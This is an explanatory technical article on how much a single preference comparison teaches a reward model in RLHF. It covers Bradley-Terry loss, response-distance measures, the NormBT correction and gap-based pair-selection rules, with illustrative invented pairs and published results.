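# Measuring how much a preference pair teaches a reward model

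## What one comparison can teach a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how well the response matches what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. The judgments are usually comparisons. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the practice to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011 to infer an objective from qualitative feedback instead of numerical rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a practical reason for using comparisons with language models: people often find it much easier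 to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch.

A comparison is quick to make but provides very little information, only which of two responses the annotator prefers. Some pairs teach a reward model far more than others, and annotation costs money, so researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much a pair teaches.

### From a label to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who is president of South Africa, an older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does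 not record whether the reason was the name, the advice or the extra length.

To build a reward model, developers commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. The language model condenses the prompt x and response y into a list of numbers, the features φ(x, y), which has 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B. Developers usually read these features at the token that ends the text, the arrangement that *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes. The new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, so the score is r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y).

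Training also needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, then

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives more than 0.99. The training loss for one pair, −log σ(reward gap), is close to zero when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the gap when the rejected response scores higher. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

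Two consequences matter for everything that follows. Scores enter the formula only through their difference, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing, and comparisons can never establish that a response is good, only that it is better than another. And with a linear score the reward gap equals w · d, where d is the difference between the two responses' features. Fitting the scoring layer is then ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, applies the same kind of loss to the language model itself and does without a separate reward model.)

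Bradley-Terry is an assumption about how people choose, and real votes depart from it somewhat. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examined 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers. If every model had one underlying score, the log-odds of the votes would sum to zero around any cycle of models. They did not, and Xing rejected the single-score hypothesis at the 1% level. The misfit was small, about 0.0034 bits per comparison, and pooling votes from many users and prompts could have caused it.

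Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the assumption fails, training converges on the closest preference probabilities that a score can represent. The measure of closeness weights each comparison by how often it occurs in the data, so the choice of pairs affects the result even with unlimited labels.

### One bit, and the question it answers

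A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this limit to work out how many comparisons a ranking needs. For n objects in a d-dimensional space, the minimum is on the order of 2d · log₂ n. In one dimension, a binary search reaches this minimum because every answer halves the remaining possibilities. In two dimensions, some arrangements may take at least n − 1 comparisons because the available questions don't divide the possibilities as evenly.

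So a label can carry at most one bit, and it does so only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. Xing distinguishes a label's entropy from its information with the example of an annotator who tosses a coin without looking at the responses. The resulting labels are perfectly unpredictable but contain no information about quality. Xing also measured the information in an existing dataset of 31,854 comparisons, in which 25 participants chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A label carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. These figures do not transfer to comparisons of chatbot answers, which are a different task. But those labels probably also carry much more information about which answer is better than about how much better it is, since a choice between two options doesn't record the size of the difference.

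The two responses determine what the bit is about. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a matter of design, since whoever selects the pairs determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. Three invented pairs illustrate this. Suppose a reward model has only two features, substance and style, and its current weights are (1, 0), so style has no effect on the score.

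| Pair | The two responses | Annotators | Feature difference | Reward gap | Model's probability for the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two worked solutions, alike except for one wrong step in the rejected one | Agree | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | A refusal (chosen) and compliance with a harmful request (rejected) | Agree | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| C | Two equally good answers that differ only in style | Split evenly | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.50 |

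All the figures are made up. A real reward model has thousands of features, and hardly any of them has a name.

A training step on one pair shifts the weights along that pair's feature difference. Labels on A and B, however many there are, can therefore change only the weight on substance. Pair C changes only the weight on style, and its single label depends on which annotator happened to get it. With another annotator, the chosen and rejected responses would swap and the feature difference would be (0, −2). One label on C thus pushes the weight on style away from zero in an arbitrary direction. A hundred labels, split evenly, would pull it back to zero, which is both its starting value and the correct one.

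The model's probabilities for A and C are almost the same, 0.55 and 0.50, but it is uncertain for different reasons. It hasn't learned something about A that annotators know, and a label can correct this. People disagree about C, so the model's even odds are correct. Much of the difficulty in scoring preference pairs comes from telling these two situations apart.

Xing shows that an even split among annotators is also ambiguous, because the two responses may be close in value or may differ a good deal in a way that is hard to notice. If the annotators of pair A were in a hurry and missed the wrong step, their votes would look like the votes on C.

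Real annotators also tend to agree less than those in A and B. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite earlier agreement rates of 73% between annotators on general instructions and 76% on summaries. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which sorts annotator disagreements by cause, attributes many to taste in style and format, as in C, but also finds frequent disagreement over refusals. B is thus plausible only for a request that almost everyone would call harmful. In A, annotators may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, a weakness that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions. Bradley-Terry may also fit pairs like A poorly, because the chosen response is often an edited version of the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model is sure to fit when the two responses are independent given the prompt, and they use this kind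 of editing as their example of a strong violation.

### What "the information in a pair" can mean

People who speak of an informative pair may have quite different quantities in mind, and several apparent contradictions between measures go back to this.

How to measure what a pair teaches depends on whether its label is already known. On pair B, the model expects the refusal to win with probability 0.88. Surprise is usually measured as −log₂ of the probability of what happened. That gives 0.18 bits if the refusal wins and about 3.1 bits if it loses, for a probability-weighted average of 0.53 bits. The one-bit ceiling applies to this average, so a single outcome can exceed it. Someone deciding which pairs to send to annotators doesn't have the labels yet and can use only averages like this one. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which uses an expert's comparisons to help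 choose experiments, also values a comparison by averaging what its two possible answers would be worth, weighted by their probabilities. Someone cleaning a labelled dataset knows which answer came back. But a surprise of 3.1 bits on pair B could come from the most instructive label in the dataset or from an annotator's mistake, and the figure is the same in both cases.

A pair's value also depends on the other pairs. *Selection by pairwise comparisons with limited resources*, a study of how to find the best of many candidates, measures the value of a new comparison by how much it changes the uncertainty left after all earlier comparisons. After a thousand pairs like B, another one adds almost nothing, while the first pair whose responses differ in style provides information about style that the earlier pairs didn't.

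The same goes for real datasets. Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested each model on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following responses. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% after training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, to 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback's own pairs. They explain this range by the size of the reward gaps together with what they call connectivity, which is roughly how well the differences within the training pairs cover those within the test pairs. The datasets might well have ranked differently on a test of safety questions.

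Finally, a measure of information may be specific to one reward model or meant for all of them. If the invented model has weights of (10, 0) instead of (1, 0), the reward gap on pair A rises from 0.2 to 2. Its probability for the chosen response becomes 0.88, the same as the first model's on pair B, so a correct label teaches it much less. Shen and colleagues, who proposed "information content" as a metric for comparing datasets in 2024, expect the informativeness of an example to vary with the model. They mention the extreme case of a language model that has already gone through RLHF on the same dataset. A score computed from the texts alone takes little compute, but it is the same for every model, so it cannot reflect what a particular model has already learned.

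### What counts as generalising

A reward model generalises if it ranks responses correctly outside its training data, whether they come from the same source or a different one. RLHF trains the reward model separately from the language model, so developers can test it on its own, an advantage that Kaufmann and colleagues stress. Pukdee and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that, for a prompt and two responses drawn from a test distribution Q, the model's reward gap has the same sign as the true one. Because accuracy depends on Q, an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what the test pairs were.

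The simplest measure is held-out accuracy. Developers set some labelled pairs aside before training and count how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. This measure is limited because it relies on labels in place of the true scores, which nobody knows. On pairs like C, no model can match a single annotator's label more than half the time on average.

Benchmarks use curated pairs from many sources, and RewardBench is the best known. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,865 mostly unpublished prompts. The reward model normally has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25%. The maths and safety domains resemble pairs A and B. The Ties domain, with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", is close to C. To do well there, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the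 spread among the correct answers' scores must be smaller than the gap between them and the incorrect answers' scores.

A reward model's held-out accuracy can improve without its benchmark scores improving. When Shen and colleagues enlarged their training sets, held-out accuracy rose modestly, but RewardBench performance often stayed flat and sometimes fell.

Best-of-N tests a reward model in use. A language model produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response is checked against a separate standard, such as the known answer to a maths problem. Malik and colleagues did this with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results. *RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark, reports that reward models with higher scores on it also had better best-of-N results on code and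 maths.

Training a language model against the reward model is a harsher test, and accuracy predicts its outcome less well. Malik and colleagues did this with 17 reward models. Among those that matched the language model in origin and training prompts, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. Reward models built on a different base often failed to help, even with top scores. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of returning only a score. They did about equally well on three benchmarks, but the language model trained with one kept improving, while the language model trained with the other collapsed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also finds that the most accurate checkpoint of a judge may not be the best one to train against.

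*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Ranking accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but an error on a response that the language model almost never produces hardly affects training. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because it keeps the language model from settling on that response. The paper's metrics, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually track the results of training better than plain accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak.

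## Measuring how different the two responses are

If two responses are identical, their feature difference is zero and no label on the pair can change the reward model. The more they differ, the more a label could in principle teach the model. Measuring this difference requires no labels and, in the simplest version, no reward model, so scoring every candidate pair takes very little effort.

The invented pairs show the weakness of this idea. Pair A's two worked solutions differ by only one wrong step, the smallest difference of any pair, yet the model still has something to learn about that step. The responses in pair C differ ten times as much, but annotators split evenly on which is better.

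### Comparing the texts

The method that takes the least compute uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The open-source library Sentence Transformers offers many such models. Its *Pretrained Models* page rates all-mpnet-base-v2 highest for quality among the general-purpose models and lists all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as five times faster. The procedure has four steps.

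1. Embed the two responses separately with the same model. Leave out the prompt, which both responses share and which would make every pair look more alike.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings u and v, which is u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Swapping the responses changes nothing, so the label is not needed.
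3. Plot the similarities of the whole dataset as a histogram, and read some pairs from both ends.
4. Choose a threshold, and treat the pairs below it as dissimilar.

The right similarity threshold depends on the embedding model. In the library's examples, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B gives a similarity of 0.19 between a question about the Red Planet and a sentence about photosynthesis. Another model, instructor-large, gives about 0.70 between a question about yams and each of two passages on American discrimination law. The texts are unrelated in both cases, so a cut-off of 0.5 would work for the first model and fail for the second. Taking the least similar quarter of the dataset avoids this problem.

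Long responses cause another problem. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 uses only the first 256 word pieces (words or fragments of words) of a text. In the Hugging Face discussion *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, Tom Aarsen of Sentence Transformers explained that the model was trained on texts shorter than that, and that longer inputs gave worse results than cutting them off. Loading the model through the more general transformers library bypasses the limit and gives the worse results. Either way, the similarity of two long answers mostly reflects how they begin.

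The histogram mainly reflects how a dataset was built. Shen and colleagues found far more similar pairs in HH-RLHF, whose responses come from one family of language models, than in UltraFeedback. Similar pairs still outnumber dissimilar ones in their Chatbot Arena data, even though those votes cover a much wider range of models than the other datasets. The task also matters, because two summaries of the same post have to cover the same content and so tend to be similar. Where a dataset ranks several responses to one prompt, lower-ranked responses tend to be further from the top one. Distance therefore partly reflects the difference in quality, along with the other ways the responses differ.

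The difference between two responses doesn't show which one is better, since it is the same whichever response comes first. Scoring each response separately doesn't help much either. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared the similarity scores of chosen and rejected responses and found nearly identical distributions, both peaking at around 0.75 to 0.85. Length was hardly more useful, averaging 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones.

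### Whether dissimilar pairs train better reward models

Shen and colleagues tested this directly in 2024 on four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, the Chatbot Arena votes without ties, and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They removed examples longer than 512 tokens, embedded the responses with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and labeled a pair "high information" if the cosine similarity between its two responses was below 0.8.

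They then trained reward models on high-information pairs and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size, so that the amount of data could not explain a difference. The base models were OPT with 350 million parameters, TinyLlama with 1 billion, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. They measured accuracy on an evaluation set from the same dataset.

The high-information pairs often gave the smallest model better accuracy, but they made little difference for the models with a billion parameters or more. Shen and colleagues had expected a general benefit and offer two explanations for not finding one. One is that the embedding model has at most 33 million parameters, and its measure of similarity may be of little use to a reward model with billions of parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. The other is that the value of a pair may depend on the base model.

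If most pairs in a dataset already fall below 0.8, a random sample consists largely of high-information pairs, so selection can make little difference. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed less on responses of similar quality, so selecting dissimilar responses may also select cleaner labels. If so, the small model may have improved because of the cleaner labels rather than the contrast between responses. An evaluation set from the same source cannot show whether what a model learns from either sample carries over to other data.

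The experiment is dated, because its models and its embedding are old and small, but it is still a good reason not to discard similar pairs by default. A larger embedding model is easy to try, but when Shen and colleagues compared several alternatives, the resulting distances correlated highly with one another. All of those models represent what a text is about, which may be the wrong thing to measure.

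*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tries to change that by tuning the embedding on preferences. One test uses surveys in which people wrote down their opinion and then rated other people's statements from 0 to 6. If distance reflects preference, people should give higher ratings to statements closer to their own text. The tuned embeddings followed the ratings more closely than the original did, and after an adjustment for each topic, the rank correlation passed 0.7 in a validation group asked about abortion. The paper calls this only "some evidence". Opinions on abortion are also very different from two answers to a coding question, and the test does not involve training a reward model.

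Others doubt that more difference is desirable. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues that when two responses differ in few respects, a model has fewer irrelevant differences to pick up, so the label gives a clearer signal. On this view, the ideal dataset consists of pairs like A, most of which the 0.8 threshold would remove.

### Distance inside the reward model

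If a pair's value depends on the model, it makes sense to measure the distance between the two responses with the reward model's own features. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Distance Distracts* that this distance also has a definite role in training, unlike the similarity of two text embeddings.

The derivation is short. With a reward gap of w · d, where d is again the feature difference, the loss on the pair is −log σ(w · d). Two facts give its gradient, the direction and size of the change that a training step makes to the weights (before scaling by the learning rate, and with the sign reversed):

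- When the reward gap grows by a small amount, the loss falls by 1 − σ(w · d) times that amount.
- When the weights w change, the reward gap changes in proportion to d.

Multiplying them gives a gradient of −(1 − σ(w · d)) d, and its size is

‖gradient‖ = (1 − σ(w · d)) × ‖d‖.

The first factor is the prediction error, the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred. It is near 0 when the model was confident and right, and near 1 when it was confident and wrong. The second factor, ‖d‖, is the representation distance, the straight-line distance between the two responses' features just before the score layer. The formula does not make this distance depend on the prediction error.

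The table applies it to the three invented pairs. The last column uses their mean distance, 1.4, in a correction that Xie and colleagues propose, which is explained later.

| Pair | Prediction error | Representation distance | Size of the update | Size after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one wrong step | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| B: refusal against compliance | 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
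| C: style only | 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

A label on pair B moves the weights more than two and a half times as far as a label on pair A, even though the model already gives the correct ranking of B a probability of 88% and is close to guessing on A. A label on pair C moves them eleven times as far as a label on A, but in an arbitrary direction.

In the invented model, the imbalance between A and B does little harm because both pairs push up the same weight. In a real model, the features that separate a refusal from a harmful answer probably don't help much to find a wrong step in a calculation, so large updates from pairs like B may not improve the model on pairs like A. Xie and colleagues analyse only the size of updates and leave their direction to future work.

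The formula is exact for the score layer. Training usually changes the rest of the network as well, and there the proof gives only an upper limit on the update. The proof assumes that if two responses have nearly equal features, a change in the network's parameters affects both nearly equally. Under this assumption, a small distance guarantees a small update, but the update can also be small when the distance is large. Representation distance is used as an approximation of how sensitive the reward gap is to all the parameters. The correlation between the two was 0.93 for a reward model built on gemma-2b-it. For one built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training, so the distance can be a fairly rough guide early in training.

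Xie and colleagues also checked for this effect in practice. They grouped pairs with almost the same prediction error, and within each group the updates grew with representation distance. Among RewardBench categories, the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest updates.

In one of their examples, the two responses differ by a single letter. The prompt asks for a function in the programming language Go that returns the largest prime factor of a non-prime number. The correct version tests whether each divisor, j, is prime, while the rejected version tests the original number, n. Since n is never prime, the test always fails and the function always returns 1. A reward model trained with the standard loss ranked this pair wrongly.

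### Correcting for distance

The correction, called NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by μ / ‖d‖, where μ is a running average of the representation distance over recent batches. Close pairs get a weight above 1 and distant pairs a weight below 1, so the size of an update depends mainly on the prediction error. Training treats the weight as a constant, which keeps the model from lowering its loss by moving the two responses' representations apart. The distances come from computations that training already performs, so NormBT adds negligible computation.

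As intended, setting μ to 1.4 raises the update from pair A from 0.09 to 0.63 and lowers the update from B from 0.24 to 0.17. C still produces the largest update, at 0.70, because correcting for distance does not account for disagreement between annotators. That disagreement keeps C's prediction error at 0.5, as high as for a pair the model has learned nothing about.

Xie and colleagues tested NormBT with two base models and two training sets of 80,000 pairs each. One set is a random sample of Unified-Feedback, which merges several public datasets. The other is a version of the curated Skywork-Reward-Preference collection that doesn't overlap with RewardBench. The scores are percent accuracy on RewardBench.

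| Base model | Training pairs | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | 74.70 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

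(For Llama with the standard loss on Unified-Feedback, the paper prints an average of 75.24, but its four category scores average 74.70.)

The average improved in all four settings. Reasoning, which counts for a quarter of the average, accounts for the whole gain with gemma on Unified-Feedback and with Llama on Skywork, and for a little over half of it in the other two settings. Some other categories got slightly worse. With Llama on Skywork, accuracy fell from 86.03 to 83.80 on chat and from 89.86 to 88.78 on safety. Xie and colleagues acknowledge a small trade-off for distant pairs, to which NormBT gives less weight. They also repeated a smaller version of the experiment with five random seeds for each loss. Reasoning improved by 5.16 ± 2.13 points and accounts for about 1.3 points of the average's 1.46 ± 0.61 point gain. The change in safety, −0.16 ± 0.49, could easily be chance.

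The gains are less uniform on harder benchmarks. Xie and colleagues compared a model trained with NormBT to its counterpart trained with the standard loss. On RM-Bench, the overall score rose from 57.87 to 58.98. Accuracy rose from 29.49 to 32.46 on the hard pairs, still well below the 50% expected from guessing, and fell from 84.59 to 83.81 on the easy ones. Accuracy on code stayed at 50, which is chance level, even though the correction should help with precisely the kind of single-letter bugs found there. The gain was larger on RewardBench 2, where the overall score rose from 30.08 to 34.17 and the score for precise instruction following rose from 23.75 to 31.87. Guessing yields 25% on most of that benchmark, so both models are weak, and the improvement matters more as evidence about the loss than for the quality of the reward model.

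NormBT also did better in a best-of-N test with 1,000 prompts and up to 402 responses per prompt. The standard for judging the results was a larger reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the smaller models' training pairs. The larger model would therefore share any bias in that data, so the test is weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

The results depended on how the distance was computed. When Xie and colleagues replaced it with a version based on cosine similarity, the average score for gemma-2b-it on Unified-Feedback was 71.88, slightly below the 72.25 of the standard loss, and the gain in reasoning disappeared. This is because the gradient contains the straight-line distance, which depends on both the magnitudes of the two feature vectors and the angle between them, while cosine similarity keeps only the angle. Averaging the features over all tokens, instead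 of using those at the last token, which the score layer reads, lowered the average score to 69.68. Removing the running average lowered it to 67.78, because the typical distance shifts considerably during training.

This is a second reason to be careful with the cosine similarity of text embeddings. It uses features that the reward model does not have, and cosine similarity failed even on the reward model's own features. However, the experiment was about weighting pairs that already have labels, so it does not establish that representation distance would be the better guide to which pairs a team should label.

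For that decision, the formula even seems to imply the opposite choice. NormBT strengthens the updates from close pairs, while under the standard loss a distant pair changes the model more per label. These are compatible, because a team will get little out of close pairs under the standard loss but can get more by changing the loss. But the size of a change is a poor measure of its usefulness, as pair C shows.

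### What distance cannot tell apart

Any distance between two responses includes all their differences, even those unrelated to quality. A bulleted list and a paragraph with the same content may be further apart than a correct and an incorrect proof. Length can also affect the result. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) measured the similarity of two responses using a language model's internal features, and found that this measure often correlated with the length of the responses. The paper introduced a version that corrects for length, to avoid favouring responses of a certain length when filtering data. Anyone who ranks pairs by distance should check whether the ranking mostly reflects length.

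Favoring dissimilar pairs can also narrow what a reward model learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about refusals or format but nothing subtle about truthfulness. The most dissimilar pairs are likely to include many with an obviously bad response. *DCRM* (2025) instead rates a pair highly when the reward gap is large and the distance between the responses is small, so that little of the difference is irrelevant.

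A small distance can have two causes, as Xie and colleagues point out. The responses may be near-duplicates that are equally good, or they may differ in one decisive detail that the model does not yet represent well. The standard loss gives both kinds of pair a weak update, which is appropriate only for the near-duplicates. NormBT strengthens the update for both. Suppose two responses lie 0.02 apart and the annotator picked one at random. With even odds, the standard loss gives an update of 0.01. After the correction, with μ still at 1.4, the update is 0.70, as large as the one from C. Xie and colleagues used curated data that excluded pairs with identical ratings, which removes many such cases, and they advise care with noisier data.

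Close pairs carry an extra risk in DPO, where the pairs train the language model itself. *Unintentional Unalignment* studies likelihood displacement, in which training on a pair makes even the chosen response less likely. In two standard datasets, the pairs whose responses the model represented most similarly contributed most to this displacement. The arguments for keeping or strengthening close pairs in reward modelling therefore need to be tested separately for DPO.

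A single distance also doesn't show where the two responses differ. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in every training pair to the same opening fraction of their length and trained reward models on the shortened pairs. They used gemma-2b-it as the base model and three datasets, including a mixed collection called RLHFlow. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

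| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |

Using the first half of each response worked about as well as using the whole, and for RLHFlow it worked better. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, average accuracy was 88% with either full responses or halves, and 70.5% with only the first tenth. Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal separating chosen from rejected responses is concentrated near the beginning. Their example is a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, where the first sentence of each answer is enough to tell which answer is right.

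The effect of shortening responses varied by category. For Skywork, cutting responses to 40% left the total almost unchanged because a fall in chat, from 80.7 to 70.4, offset a rise in reasoning, from 70.4 to 81.0. Nearly all of the gain for RLHFlow also came from reasoning. Part of this may come from the training set-up. Xie and colleagues used the same base model and the same Skywork pairs with full responses, tuned the learning rate extensively, and reached 78.63 with the standard loss, higher than any of the shortened versions.

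Shortened responses may work so well because good answers usually show their quality early, or because reward models learn to judge openings and the usual datasets and benchmarks do not penalise them for it. Qi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and warn that training on shortened responses may raise scores while moving models further from what people value.

If the wrong step in pair A comes in the second half of the solution, keeping only the first half of each response leaves two identical texts. Their distance is zero, and the label cannot teach the model anything. Similarly, an embedding model that reads only the first 256 word pieces would give a similarity of 1 for a long solution whose wrong step comes after that point.

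## Measuring how close the comparison is

Unlike distance, the reward gap includes only differences that affect a reward model's score. Measuring it takes one pass through the reward model for each response, then a subtraction. Before labelling, only the gap's absolute value is usable, because the annotator hasn't yet chosen a response.

Researchers can compute the gap between the two responses' rewards with the reward model in training, to see what that model already predicts. They can also compute it with an outside reward model, trained on other data, to estimate how much better one response really is. The two gaps can differ widely on the same pair, and researchers have used them to support opposite rules for selecting pairs.

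### Label entropy

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap into a probability p that the first response wins. The label entropy is then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is the surprise of the label, averaged over its two possible values. It is 1 bit at a gap of 0, 0.84 bits at 1, 0.53 at 2 and 0.06 at 5. Since entropy always falls as the gap widens, ranking pairs by highest entropy gives the same order as ranking them by smallest gap. The curve is very flat near zero, so a gap of 0.2 still gives 99% of the maximum entropy.

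The table adds an outside model, also invented, that detects the wrong step in pair A and whose score does not depend on style.

| Pair | Current model's gap | Probability | Label entropy (bits) | Annotators | Outside model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one wrong step | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.99 | Agree | 2 |
| B: refusal against compliance | 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 | Agree | 2 |
| C: style only | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Split evenly | 0 |

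These entropies describe the current model's predictions, not the annotators' behaviour, so they hardly help to distinguish A from C. When label entropy is high, the current model cannot predict the label, but a better model might not be able to either.

The number of bits also depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between reward models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bradley-Terry reward model whose scores on RewardBench range from −33.5 to 2.7. The reward model ArmoRM produced average gaps of only 0.01 to 0.04 in the datasets for *DCRM*. The formula gives more than 0.999 bits for gaps that small, so almost every pair looks like a toss-up. ArmoRM learned to predict ratings instead of choices, so its gaps are not log-odds. Ranking the pairs avoids this problem. Anyone who needs the number of bits can divide all gaps by a constant chosen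 so that the predicted probabilities match annotators' choices in a labelled sample.

### Two opposite rules

The toss-up rule sends annotators the pairs with the gap closest to zero. A label can correct the model most where the model cannot predict it, whereas on pair B the model assigns an 88% probability to the label confirming its prediction. The size of a training step also supports the rule. The average prediction error over the two possible labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, is 0.50 for A and C but only 0.21 for B.

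The largest-gap rule keeps the pairs with the widest gap, usually as measured by an outside model, because their labels are the most reliable. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) add a theoretical argument, which assumes that each label depends on the true gap plus a random error from, for example, a careless annotator or an imperfect judge.

If the true gap is 2 and the error is +2 half the time and −2 the other half, the better response wins with probability 0.98 or 0.50, which averages 0.74 instead of the correct 0.88. A reward model fitted to these labels learns a gap of about 1.05, roughly half the true one, an effect Deng and colleagues call parameter shrinkage. The errors average to zero but still lower the average probability, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. With a true gap of 6 and the same errors, the better response loses fewer than one in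 a hundred comparisons.

Selecting pairs with a large observed gap also favours pairs whose gap was overestimated by chance, which inflates the weights and offsets the shrinkage. If the chosen response wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so Deng and colleagues consider regularisation or early stopping essential to limit them.

However, shrinkage alone doesn't make a reward model's ranking less accurate. Halving every weight halves all the gaps but leaves their signs unchanged, and ranking accuracy depends only on the signs. Noise harms the ranking when it distorts some weights more than others, or when there are too few labels to average it out. Deng and colleagues tested language models, or policies, trained with DPO, where the size of the gaps matters more directly because it determines how far the policy moves from its starting point.

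Pairs that are close for the model are often close for people too, which is a problem for the toss-up rule. If 55% of annotators prefer the better response, a majority vote needs about 270 annotators to be right 95% of the time. If 90% prefer it, three are enough. A reward model pools labels across similar pairs, so it doesn't have to settle each pair separately, but it still needs many more labels to learn from close comparisons than from clear ones. The largest-gap rule avoids the need for so many labels, but it risks collecting ones like the label on B, which the model could mostly have predicted.

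Some close pairs still reflect a real preference. Annotators for HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's preference dataset, rated each response in a pair from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and also compared the two directly. Where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A rule that discards all close pairs would lose these along with the true ties.

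### What theory says about clear preferences

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result that seems to favour clear pairs. They judge a reward model by its regret, which is how much true reward is lost, on average over prompts, by choosing the response the model scores highest instead of the best response.

Their margin condition limits how often the best response barely wins. For any small t, the share of prompts on which it beats a rival with a probability of no more than ½ + t must be at most

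c · t^(α/(1−α)),

where c is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means fewer near-ties. At α = 0.5, for instance, the permitted share is proportional to t.

If E is the squared error of the estimated scores, the regret is at most a constant times E^(1/(3−2α)). Without the condition, the exponent is 1/3. Ignoring constants, E = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.22 without the condition, 0.10 at α = 0.5, and close to 0.01 as α approaches 1. The condition tightens the bound because an error in the scores causes regret only if it changes which response scores highest, and that is rare when the best response scores far above the others.

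The theorem supports the largest-gap rule less than it appears to. It takes the error E as given, so it shows that an error does less harm where preferences are clear. It does not show that training on clear pairs reduces the error. The condition also covers the prompts on which the regret is measured, and deleting close pairs from the training set does not make the comparisons the reward model will face any clearer.

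Luo and colleagues also ran simulations with small neural networks, artificial rewards and no text. They replaced the true probability of winning with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 in 10% to 80% of the 16,384 training comparisons. Regret on an unaltered test set rose and varied more between runs as the share of altered comparisons grew. They take this as support for careful data curation, which may have to include filtering out ambiguous samples.

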